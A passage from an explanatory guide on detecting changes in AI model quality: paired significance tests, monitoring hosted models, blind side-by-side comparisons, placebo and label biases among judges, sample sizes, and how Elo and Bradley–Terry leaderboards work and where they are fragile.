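The March version passes 150 tasks, or 75%, and the September version passes 138, or 69%. To test whether the fall could be luck, the team would:

1. count the losses (20) and the gains (8), which makes 28 disagreements
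2. work out the chance of at least 20 heads in 28 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 1.8%
3. compare this chance, called the p-value, with a limit chosen in advance, often 5%.

The result is below 5%, so the team has fairly good evidence of a decline. The best estimate of the decline is (20 − 8) ÷ 200, or 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 11 points.

If the team compared 75% with 69% as though the scores came from different tasks, the p-value would be about 9%, and the team might dismiss a real decline. Pairing the results helps because the same tasks are hard for both versions, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out.

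The number of disagreements also matters. With 40 losses and 28 gains, the pass rate would again fall by 6 points, but the p-value would be about 9%. When many results change in both directions, an excess of 12 losses is less surprising.

Some results differ between runs even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model with published weights, on 25,282 test questions. They then repeated the run and tried other hardware and serving software, none of which should affect quality. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results changed, because tiny rounding differences can lead to different answers. The statistical test correctly found no significant decline.

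They also tested versions that store some numbers less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run. One version changed 9.0% of results and lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, with a p-value of about 0.002%. Another changed 8.7% of results without losing any accuracy. The two would have looked about equally suspicious if judged only by the number of changed results.

Kübler and colleagues report that their method can detect a fall of only 0.3 points, but the evidence for that claim is less certain. Their three ways of combining results from different benchmarks gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6% for the model in question. They count a decline as significant if any of the three is below 5%, which makes false alarms more likely.

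Few teams have 20,000 test questions. Their formula for the test's sensitivity gives a rough guide to how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a decline at the 5% limit:

items needed ≈ 6.2 × share of results that change ÷ (fall in pass rate)²

If 10% of results change and the pass rate falls by 3 points, the team needs about 6.2 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03², or 690 items. With 50 items, it would detect only a large decline, and an insignificant result would not show that the product was unchanged. (Preference votes need their own calculation.)

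A team can save money by dropping items whose result never changes. Kübler and colleagues ran one benchmark of 12,032 questions ten times with some randomness and found 5,604 that the model always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the disagreements in two later comparisons. Keeping a few easy items is still sensible, because a serious fault could make the system fail at tasks it had always managed.

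### Monitoring a hosted model

The following routine would suit a team that depends on a vendor's model:

1. Pin a dated version wherever the vendor offers one. Vendors eventually retire old versions, and in 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted. Before switching, run the test set on the old and new versions while both are available.
2. Save a fixed test set from real work, with a rule for passing each item. Include different kinds of answer, because a test made up only of prime numbers can't distinguish ability from habit. Check whether the content is right separately from whether the format is right.
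3. Run the unchanged system twice at the start, to learn how many results vary by chance.
4. Log the settings with every run, including the date, the model name, the reasoning effort, the tools and any instructions of the team's own. Record the version of the harness too. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Code's releases by date and gives a command that shows which one is installed.
5. Rerun the tests on a schedule, and also after an update or a cluster of complaints. Spread the requests over several sessions and times of day, because a serving fault may affect only some servers.
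6. Test the product as well as the API. For Claude Code, this would include long sessions and sessions resumed after an hour's break, which a list of single questions would miss.
7. Save every answer, and apply the paired test to the results.

Release notes may leave out changes that matter. InfoQ quotes a user who objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt without telling people. It also describes complaints that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. A team should therefore record which model handled each task, if the product shows it.

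Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a team tests once a month and each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46%, assuming the runs are independent. The team should repeat any test that gives a suspicious result, preferably with new items, before it changes supplier or accuses the vendor.

If people decide which answers pass, they should mark the old and new answers together, without knowing which are which. Otherwise, a rise in their standards could look like a decline in the system.

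The combination of results suggests where to look:

| Pinned version through the API | Product | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Worse | The harness changed, or the product now uses another model |
| Worse | Worse | A serving fault |
| Same as before | Same as before | No change large enough for the test to detect, or one outside the tasks tested |

In the first case, the team can use the API to run the product's current model. If that model does as well as the pinned one, the harness is the more likely cause. The team should then send the vendor a few failed examples with the logged settings. Anthropic said it was able to find the faults in Claude Code because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

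## Building a blind side-by-side comparison

A fixed test set works well when each answer either passes or fails, but many tasks can't be graded that way. Two letters to a customer may both be correct, and someone has to read them to judge which is better. Such tasks call for a blind comparison, with both versions of the system answering the same requests.

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI assistant to draft replies to complaints. In September, the manager wants to know whether the drafts have improved since March.

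### State the claim

"AI has improved since March" is too vague to test. The manager has to say which two systems to compare, on what work, and what makes one draft better than another. Different claims need different comparisons:

| Claim | Earlier side | Later side |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's model has improved | March snapshot in a fixed harness | September snapshot in the same harness |
| The product has improved | Drafts the product wrote in March | Drafts it writes now from the same requests |
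| The best available AI has improved | Strongest model on sale in March | Strongest model on sale in September |
| Our staff get better drafts | March model with March's prompts | September model with September's prompts |

The manager should write the claim down before anyone reads the drafts. Otherwise, if the new drafts are friendlier but less accurate, people who like the new version may decide that friendliness was what mattered all along.

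### Choose the earlier model

The earlier model should be the one people were using, with the settings they used. Comparing a vendor's cheapest model from March with its most expensive one from September can create the appearance of progress, and so can letting only the newer model reason at length. If judges find the two models equally good but the new one costs half as much, that is a different kind of progress, so the manager should record prices next to the result.

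The choice of date also matters, because small improvements between releases add up. Suppose each of three releases beats the one before it in 55% of comparisons. If the odds multiply from step to step, as they do in most rating systems for such votes, the third release would beat the original model in about 65% of comparisons. Someone who compares only neighbouring releases could see three unimpressive results and miss the larger change.

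### Recover the earlier answers

If the vendor still offers the March snapshot, the company can run it and the new model on the same requests. It should run both in the same week and through the same software, so that a temporary fault or a new system prompt doesn't affect only one of them. Anyone with a copy of a model's published weights can do the same, as long as the copy isn't a compressed version that gives worse answers.

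Saved answers are the only record of the whole product as it was in March, including its harness. The assistant's chat history may contain them. People tend to bookmark unusually good or bad answers, so the company should take every draft from a particular week, or a random sample, and give the new system the same letters and policy documents. It should also tell judges the date of each complaint, so that they don't mark a draft wrong for quoting March's premium when the premium rose in June.

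If the vendor has retired the model and nobody saved its answers, the March baseline is gone. The company still has some options:

- look for a cloud provider that still hosts the same dated version
- compare the new model with the oldest version still available, and claim progress only since that version's release
- use answers that other people published at the time, if the tasks are similar enough.

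Staff's memories of March can't replace the old model's answers. A new model told to write like the old one can't replace them either, because nobody can check which of the old model's faults it has reproduced. The company can at least save a sample of this September's requests and answers to use as a baseline next year.

### Choose the tasks

The mix of tasks can decide the result. Suppose a fifth of requests are hard, and the new model is clearly better on those and no different on the rest. Judges who have to choose will prefer it about 60% of the time, because they will pick it on all of the hard requests and, by chance, on half of the easy ones. The result would be 50% if the test had only easy requests and 100% if it had only hard ones.

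Testing a new model on prompts that people collected because the old model failed on them exaggerates progress. Suppose a March model and a September model are equally good, and each fails a random 20% of requests. If a team gives the September model 100 requests that the March model failed, it will succeed on about 80. The success rate appears to have risen from 0% to 80%, but the March model would also succeed on about 80 if it were retested. The effect is smaller in practice because some requests are hard every time. Prompts collected because the old model answered them well understate progress, since some of those answers were good by chance and the new model is being compared with the old one's best results.

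The simplest remedy is to draw requests at random from the company's records before looking at any answers. If serious complaints are rare but important, the manager can include extra ones and report them separately.

Some people give every new model the same prompt. Willison asks language models to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, asks image and video generators for an otter using wifi on an aeroplane. The published results remain available after a vendor retires the model, and readers can see large changes at a glance, such as from a heap of shapes to a recognisable bird.

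Such prompts are much less useful for detecting small changes. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the programmer Sean Goedecke asks which model is better if one puts the pelican's feet correctly on the pedals and the other adds spokes to the wheels. Each picture is a single attempt, and the same model might do better or worse on another. Vendors may have trained their models on such a famous request, and viewers usually know which model drew what. A more careful comparison would collect ten drawings from each model, hide the models' names, and include animals and vehicles that nobody has used publicly. Even that would reveal little about how well the models write letters to customers.

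### Test old and new prompts on both models

People who get a better model also learn to ask for more. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. In December 2023, the researchers asked people to reproduce a picture as closely as possible by describing it to an image generator. Each of the 1,893 participants in the analysis made at least ten attempts, with a bonus for the best fifth. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another model rewrote their prompts, and participants did not know which they had.

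Software scored how similar each image was to the target. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a modest difference of about a fifth of the standard deviation. They also wrote 24% longer prompts, and were more likely to refine an earlier prompt than to start again.

To separate the model's contribution from the users', Jahani and colleagues ran both groups' prompts through both models. They did this for all the prompts at the same time, in case the models had changed since the experiment. The table gives the scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

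| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 | 0.0144 |

The newer model, DALL-E 3, improved the results of the old prompts by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Jahani and colleagues attribute the other 49% to prompt adaptation, because that part of the gain appeared only when DALL-E 3 received the prompts people wrote while using it.

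The even split between model and users depends on which changes first. If the prompts change first, while the model is still DALL-E 2, they add only 0.0020, which is not statistically different from zero. The newer model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Much of the gain came from the combination, since the longer descriptions helped only a model that could follow them. The even split therefore describes people who switch to the newer model first and then learn to prompt it.

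The estimate is also imprecise. The p-value of 0.024 for the users' share implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so prompt adaptation could account for a small part of the gain or for most of it. The experiment covers one pair of image generators and sessions of up to 25 minutes. Office workers have months to adapt, but they may experiment less without a bonus.

The complaints team should therefore test both March's and September's prompts on both models. With 50 prompts from each month, that means 200 drafts and 100 comparisons. The March prompts show what someone would gain by upgrading without changing how they work, while the September prompts show what today's staff would lose by going back. In the DALL-E experiment, that loss was considerably larger than the gain. A team that has only saved answers from March can compare the models only on March's prompts, which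 may understate how much the new model helps people who have learned to use it.

Conversations are harder to replay than single prompts. If an employee's second message was "make the apology shorter", sending it to a model whose first draft contained no apology makes no sense. The team can either compare only first drafts, or randomly assign staff to one of the models without telling them which and compare the finished letters.

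The team should also find out what the product does to a prompt before the model receives it, because this can change the result. When GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts of Jahani and colleagues' third group, the advantage of DALL-E 3 over DALL-E 2 fell by 58%. The rewriting often added details or changed the meaning, which made it harder to copy a particular picture.

### Keep the tasks up to date

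Prompts also change because different people start using a system. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied WildChat, a collection of a million requests sent to OpenAI's models through a free service between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the English-language requests into twelve periods and measured how similar the periods were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96, while earlier and later periods averaged 0.54, with lower scores for periods further apart in time.

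In a small sample of WildChat prompts that Seegmiller and Preum read, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format. One early user asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", while a later one set out a structure and guidelines for writing descriptions of images. WildChat's users changed over time, so the difference does not show how much any one person adapted.

The researchers also trained small models on earlier requests and compared them with models trained on requests up to the later date. On the later requests, an AI judge preferred the up-to-date model in 44% of comparisons and the outdated one in 37%, a fairly small difference. The paper's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, comes mainly from comparisons between groups of users and between places rather than over time.

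A prompt set from March will gradually stop representing the company's work. The team can keep half the set fixed so that results from different dates remain comparable, and replace the other half with recent requests.

### Hide which system is which

People tend to rate a system more highly when they expect it to help, even if it does nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, although there was no such AI. In the second of two experiments, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without it. They solved about 24 either way, but afterwards rated their performance higher with the AI.

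The first experiment analysed data from 255 people. Participants who heard that the AI responded to their mistakes rated their own performance higher than the control group did, but those who heard that it read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam did not. Neither description significantly changed how many puzzles people solved.

*The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2015) found a similar effect on how absorbed people felt in a survival game. In the study, 21 people played the game twice for 20 minutes, once supposedly with an AI that adapted to the player. The average score on an immersion questionnaire was 119.9 with the imaginary AI and 111.9 without it. When 40 other people played only one version each, the averages were 124.2 and 116.0.

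The game created a new map at random each time, and players attributed the differences to the AI. One said that the AI had put them somewhere safer and supplied what they needed, while another complained that it sent monsters before they had learned to cope. Someone who knows they are using a new model may likewise mistake a lucky answer for a sign that the model is better.

A warning may not solve the problem. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen. They told about half of them that an AI would make their performance worse and increase their stress. These participants still expected to do better with the AI, much as the others did. There was no AI, but both groups performed better on average when they believed it was on. A statistical model of their responses suggested that they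 were taking in information faster. If staff work with a model during a test, knowing its name could therefore affect their work as well as their opinions.

These experiments all compared AI with no AI. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) came closer to the manager's problem by giving people a real model under a true or false name. Their 162 participants each used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a picture, write a message about a job and invent funny acronyms. Some saw a page describing a stronger model than theirs, and others saw one describing a weaker model. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that they were using GPT-5.

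Before starting, people who expected a stronger model than the one they used rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed during the session but did not close completely. The description of the model had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people used. How well people did in the tasks did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Whether it had met their expectations was a much better predictor.

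The description affected how people worked and whether they felt the model had met their expectations. Both effects were largest in the acronym task, which had no right answer. That task always came last, so the effects may have been larger because people had spent more time with the model by then.

Morabito and colleagues used visible names in their experiment, whereas Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until visitors have voted. The experiment therefore cannot show how much expectations affect Arena's rankings, although the researchers extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards. It does show that if a company asks staff to rate "the new model", their expectations could bias the ratings.

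Expectations do not always affect later ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse over three rounds, and told them the mouse was AI-assisted in two of the rounds. The students expected to do better in those two. Afterwards, they rated the mouse similarly for effort and ease of use in all three rounds, and their speed and accuracy did not differ significantly. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. A mouse also gives its user constant feedback, so expectations may affect ratings of a mouse less than ratings of a letter.

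Hiding the names is the safest choice because nobody can predict how strongly expectations will affect a particular group of judges. It also takes little effort, since a colleague who won't be judging can prepare the drafts and keep the key. If the team can't hide the system's identity, for example because judges have to use the whole product, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring expectations and accounting for them in the analysis. The manager could ask each judge beforehand how good they think each version is, then check whether the result depends on the judges with the highest expectations.

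### Remove the giveaways

Judges may recognise a system from its answers. The colleague who prepares the drafts should remove any mention of the model's name, its maker or the date its knowledge ends, but it is less obvious how to handle other clues.

**Side of the screen.** Some judges favour whichever answer they read first, so the team should put the September draft on the left in exactly half of the pairs, chosen at random. Suppose it wins 31 of 50 comparisons on the left and 27 of 50 on the right. It wins 58% overall, and being on the left seems to add about 4 points, though that could be luck. If the September draft had always been on the left, the team would have reported 62%.

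A judge who watches the answers appear may recognise the faster model or prefer it for its speed. Showing only finished drafts hides the difference in speed. If speed matters to the company, it can time the two systems and report the results separately.

One version may format its answers with headings and bold type while the other writes plain paragraphs. Judges should see this formatting unless customers receive plain text, because it is part of the quality when customers can see it.

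Longer answers often win because they look more thorough. When Chatbot Arena's operators began publishing style-adjusted rankings in August 2024, they found that length influenced votes far more than headings, lists or bold type did. The insurance company could avoid much of this problem by asking both versions for at most 200 words, if it would want answers that short in practice.

When the lengths still differ, the team can look at the results separately. Suppose there are 200 comparisons, and the September draft is longer in 150 of them:

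| | Comparisons | September draft wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September draft is longer | 150 | 100 | 67% |
| September draft is shorter | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 60% |

Averaging 67% and 40% gives about 53%, a rough estimate of how often the September version would win if each version wrote the longer draft equally often. Most of its apparent lead is therefore associated with length. Judges may still have had good reason to prefer the longer drafts, for example if those drafts answered a question that the shorter ones missed. The adjusted figure removes the credit for such useful additions as well as for padding, so the team should report the raw and adjusted figures and read some of the longer drafts.

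Another method is to have a third model rewrite all the answers in the same style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) did this with research proposals, using Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges. The rewriting can change the content, as it often did with the prompts in the DALL-E experiment. A rewritten letter is also no longer the one the customer would receive. This method suits a test of ideas or facts better than a test of writing.

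After each choice, the team can ask the judge which draft came from the newer version. A judge can guess correctly without recognising the version, because someone who believes that newer models are better will guess that their favourite draft is the newer one, and will often be right if the model has improved. Guesses on pairs where the judge had no preference are more informative. If judges usually guess correctly on those too, something other than quality is revealing which draft is newer.

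### Choose the judges

A judge has to be able to see the difference being claimed. Customers can say which of two replies is clearer or more polite, but they may prefer a reply that promises a payment their policy excludes. To catch that error, the company needs a claims specialist or a check against the policy.

Goedecke describes a related problem with models that surpass their users. As a modest chess player, he would have noticed chess programs improving only until they could beat him every time. After that, they would all have seemed equally strong, though today's programs have about double the rating of those from the 1980s. He suggests that language models could likewise seem to stop improving once they know more than the person judging them. His opinion piece does not show that models have kept improving, but it does mean that two answers may differ greatly in quality even when a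 non-expert sees no difference.

People can measure chess programs that are far better than any human because the programs can play each other, and anyone can see which one won. Other work sometimes has outcomes that are as easy to check, such as whether code passes its tests, whether a spreadsheet's totals agree with the accounts, or whether a reference exists. Where such a check is possible, it should take precedence over which output people prefer.

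Much professional work has no such check, so experts have to read it, and they need time. Goedecke thinks people cannot judge a solution without working on the problem themselves, so he gives a new model the same programming task he is doing. For the insurance company, this could mean having a specialist decide what the customer is owed before reading either draft.

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies expert judgement on a larger scale. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

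In the original results, from October 2025, the best models were approaching the experts in quality, and scores had been rising roughly in a straight line. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with the professionals, and several newer models have come out since. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more reasoning effort and more background information, so a comparison should give both models the same amount of each. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, which a company can use as patterns for its own.

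AI models can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but they need the same precautions as people. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, AI judges scored identical research proposals differently depending on which author's name they saw, and the real author made no significant difference. The label raised some scores, such as novelty, and lowered feasibility. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge each other's writing. In one comparison, Claude's score fell from 60% under its own name to about 18% when its texts were labelled as Gemini's. The team should hide names from AI judges too, and show them each pair in both orders.

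A comparison that uses an AI judge should also have people judge some of the same pairs. Morabito and colleagues used GPT-5 to score their participants' work, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.30, about as closely as the human raters' scores did with each other. Both correlations are weak, partly because people disagree about what is funny or persuasive. GPT-5's correlation with human scores was 0.48 for work done with Claude models but only 0.18 for work done with GPT models, so an AI judge that seems adequate overall may be unreliable for one of the two systems being compared.

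### Ask for a preference and a verdict on acceptability

Each judge should say which draft is better and whether each one is good enough to send. The company should define "good enough" beforehand, for instance as a reply that states the policy correctly and needs less than two minutes of editing. Judges should be able to say they have no preference, so they don't have to invent one.

Suppose judges prefer the September draft in 70 of 100 pairs, but find only 42 of the September drafts acceptable, compared with 35 from March. The assistant has improved, but staff still have to rewrite most of its letters. Judges could also prefer 70 of the September drafts if 96 from September and 95 from March were acceptable. The newer letters would then be nicer, but they would save staff little extra work.

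A judge who sees a poor draft next to an excellent one may reject it more readily than if it had appeared alone, much as listeners in the speech tests rated voices lower when the other voices were better. The results are therefore cleaner if one group of colleagues chooses between pairs and another group marks single drafts as acceptable or not. Because judges see the old and new drafts in the same period, they apply the same standard to both. Re-anchoring is necessary only if the company wants to compare these verdicts with ones from another date.

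Before the real test, the team can try the procedure on two sets of drafts from the same model, without telling the judges. The judges' preferences should split about evenly. If they prefer one set by 28 to 12, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, the team should look for a fault in the preparation, such as different formatting or an unbalanced order. The trial also shows how often judges express a preference between drafts of equal quality, which helps the team decide how many comparisons to run in the real test.

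## Counting the votes and knowing how many are needed

Suppose the insurance company runs its test. Its new model and the model it used last quarter each draft replies to the same 200 complaints. Ten employees read 20 pairs of drafts each, without knowing which model wrote which. Their verdicts (invented here) are:

| Verdict | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| New model's draft is better | 84 |
| Old model's draft is better | 56 |
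| Tie | 36 |
| Both are bad | 24 |

The employees cast 140 decisive votes, meaning votes for one draft over the other. The new model won 84 of them, so its win share is 84 ÷ 140, or 60%.

Another 200 complaints would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how different:

win share ± 1.96 × √(win share × (1 − win share) ÷ decisive votes)

Here it runs from 52% to 68%. The new model is probably better, but its lead could be slight or large.

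The team can also run a sign test. It uses the same coin-toss calculation as the paired test on fixed tasks, but counts extreme results in both directions, because the new model might have turned out worse. The chance of at least 84 heads or at least 84 tails in 140 tosses is about 2%.

### Ties and "both are bad" votes

The team can drop the ties or count each one as half a win for each model. Chatbot Arena's ranking has used the second method. The choice changes the win share:

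| Method | New model's share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties and "both are bad" | 84 of 140, or 60% | 52% to 68% |
| Count ties as half, drop "both are bad" | 102 of 176, or 58% | 51% to 64% |
| Count both as half | 114 of 200, or 57% | 51% to 63% |

Dropping the ties hardly changes the evidence that the new model is better. It makes the lead look larger but leaves fewer votes, and Kübler and colleagues show that these two effects cancel out in their test for pass-or-fail tasks.

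The choice matters more for the size of the improvement. If the new model had won 12 comparisons, lost 8 and tied 180, its share of decisive votes would still be 60%. With each tie counted as half a win, its score would be 51%, which better reflects how rarely anyone could tell the drafts apart.

The team should choose its method before counting and publish all four numbers. It should count "both are bad" votes separately from ties, since two good drafts and two useless ones are very different results for the company. "Both are bad" votes may also become more common as people's standards rise, as they did on Chatbot Arena, which would leave fewer decisive votes from the same amount of reading.

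### How many votes the test needs

A small test can easily miss a real improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting one at the usual 5% limit, the team needs:

decisive votes ≈ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the new model's true win rate in decisive votes, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit in both directions, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The last column of the table assumes that 30% of comparisons end without a decisive vote, as in the example.

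| True win rate | Decisive votes needed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | about 1,120 |
| 60% | 194 | about 280 |
| 70% | 47 | about 70 |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. With 140 decisive votes, the company had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%.

Small tests also exaggerate the improvements they detect. With 140 decisive votes, a result is significant only if one model wins at least 83, or 59%. If the new model's true win rate were 55%, any significant result in its favour would make its lead look almost twice as large as it is.

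One person trying ten requests can detect only a very large improvement. If none of the ten comparisons is a tie, the new model has to win at least nine for a significant result. It has a 74% chance of doing so if its true win rate is 90%, but only a 5% chance at 60% and a 2% chance at 55%. At 55%, the old model would win more of the ten comparisons about a quarter of the time. Someone who tries ten requests and finds the new model no better has therefore learned little about whether it is slightly better.

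The team should also fix the number of comparisons in advance. If it checks the result at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the p-value is below 5%, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

### Votes from the same person or on the same prompt

These calculations assume that the votes are independent. But an employee who likes short letters will tend to keep voting for the more concise model. Fourteen votes from that employee are weaker evidence of what staff in general prefer than one vote from each of 14 people.

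A common correction estimates how many independent votes the results are worth:

effective votes = votes ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of votes per person, and r measures how alike one person's votes are. r is 0 if one person's votes are no more alike than votes from different people, and 1 if each person always votes for the same model. In the example, m averages 14. If r is 0.1, the 140 votes count as about 61 independent votes (140 ÷ 2.3). The confidence interval widens to 48–72%, so the result is no longer significant.

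Having the same people compare more drafts helps less and less. With ten judges and an r of 0.1, the effective number of votes stays below 100 however many drafts they compare. To detect a small improvement, the company would have to recruit more judges.

As a simple check, the team can count people instead of votes. Suppose seven of the ten employees chose the new model more often, two chose the old one more often, and one was evenly split. A sign test, which leaves out the evenly split employee, gives a p-value of 18%. This check is strict because it ignores how strongly each person leaned.

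A better method is to use a computer to resample people, keeping each person's votes together. The program draws ten times at random from the ten employees, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the win share from their votes. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval that allows for people's habits, though with only ten people it is rough.

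Repeated prompts cause the same problem. If five people judge the same two drafts, their votes show fairly well which draft is better, but the complaint those drafts answer may be unusual. The team can resample complaints the same way it resamples people. If both people and complaints repeat, it should at least calculate the interval once by resampling people and once by resampling complaints, and report the wider one.

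Public rankings have to deal with repeated prompts too. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, limits how many votes it counts on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

A win share is enough to compare two models. To rank dozens, most of which have met only some of the others, Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a single strength score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

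chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A computer then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. The table shows what some rating gaps between two models mean, and how many decisive votes between those models a team would need for an 80% chance of detecting each gap.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the stronger model | Decisive votes needed |
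|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 53% | about 2,400 |
| 100 points | 64% | 98 |
| 245 points | 80% | 19 |

The insurance company's 60% corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, with a confidence interval from 13 to 132 if the votes are independent. The gap is about 56 points if ties count as half a win for each side, so two people can report different gaps from the same votes depending on how they treat ties.

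Only the gaps between Chatbot Arena scores have meaning. Chatbot Arena set one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and placed the others relative to it, as Huang, Shen and colleagues explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). Setting Mixtral at zero would have left the ranking unchanged.

Chatbot Arena originally used the Elo system itself, which updates the ratings after every vote:

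new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one vote can move a rating. The site's early code, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024), set K at 4. A model with a 100-point advantage has an expected result of 0.64, so a win raises its rating by 4 × (1 − 0.64), or 1.4 points, and a loss lowers it by 2.6.

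In this system, recent votes count most. That suits chess players, whose strength changes, but not a frozen model, whose strength stays the same. The Bradley–Terry calculation uses all the votes at once, so their order makes no difference. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site's original operator switched to it in December 2023 because it gave more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

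### Models that never met

Bradley–Terry can compare two models that were never directly compared, provided that a chain of other comparisons links them. Suppose the insurance company's old model had also won 60% of decisive votes against an earlier one. Winning 60% of the time means odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the odds from the two comparisons gives 2.25 to 1, so the new model should beat the earliest one about 69% of the time.

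Each link adds uncertainty. If each test had 140 independent decisive votes, the confidence interval for the 69% would run from about 58% to 78%. A direct comparison with the same number of votes would be more precise, so a team that still has the earliest model's drafts should use them.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. Suppose A beats B mostly on programming requests, and B beats C mostly on letter writing. Multiplying the odds could then give the wrong odds for A against C on either kind of work. A chain of comparisons through retired models has a similar weakness, because the old votes reflect what people asked at the time.

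### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate shows how often one answer is better, but not by how much. A model that always adds a slightly warmer closing sentence might win 80% of comparisons without saving anyone any work. Another might win only 53% because its letters are much the same as its predecessor's, but the company would gain far more from it because it no longer promises payments that the policy excludes.

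Converting the result to Elo points doesn't help, because a rating gap is a win rate in another form. The insurance team could have judges mark each preference as slight or strong, and count serious errors separately. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that public rankings should record how confident voters are.

### When a few votes decide the leader

Huang and colleagues tested how much public rankings depend on individual votes. They used a fast approximation to find the votes that most favoured the leader over its nearest rival, removed them, and recalculated the ratings. The table shows how few removals changed the leader in some of their data.

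| Ranking | Results removed | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. These losses lower a rating more than losses to an equal, because the model should almost never lose to such weak opponents. Removing the two votes moved this version past another version of GPT-4 into first place.

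This means that the top two models were practically tied, so a buyer had little reason to prefer the one listed first. Because the researchers looked for the most damaging votes, the result does not mean that two random votes would usually change the leader. The much larger gaps further down a ranking are harder to reverse.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges made its ranking sturdier. But MT-bench also included only six models, and in any ranking, more votes must be removed to displace a leader with a larger advantage.

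A team can run a version of this check on its own results. In the insurance company's test, removing five of the new model's wins would raise the p-value above 5%, even if the votes were independent. It would take 28 removals to erase the new model's lead.

### Private tests and unequal sampling

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million comparisons to examine how Chatbot Arena chose which models to show and whose scores to publish. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of their models less often than its rivals.

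Singh and colleagues mainly criticize private testing. Companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers found 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

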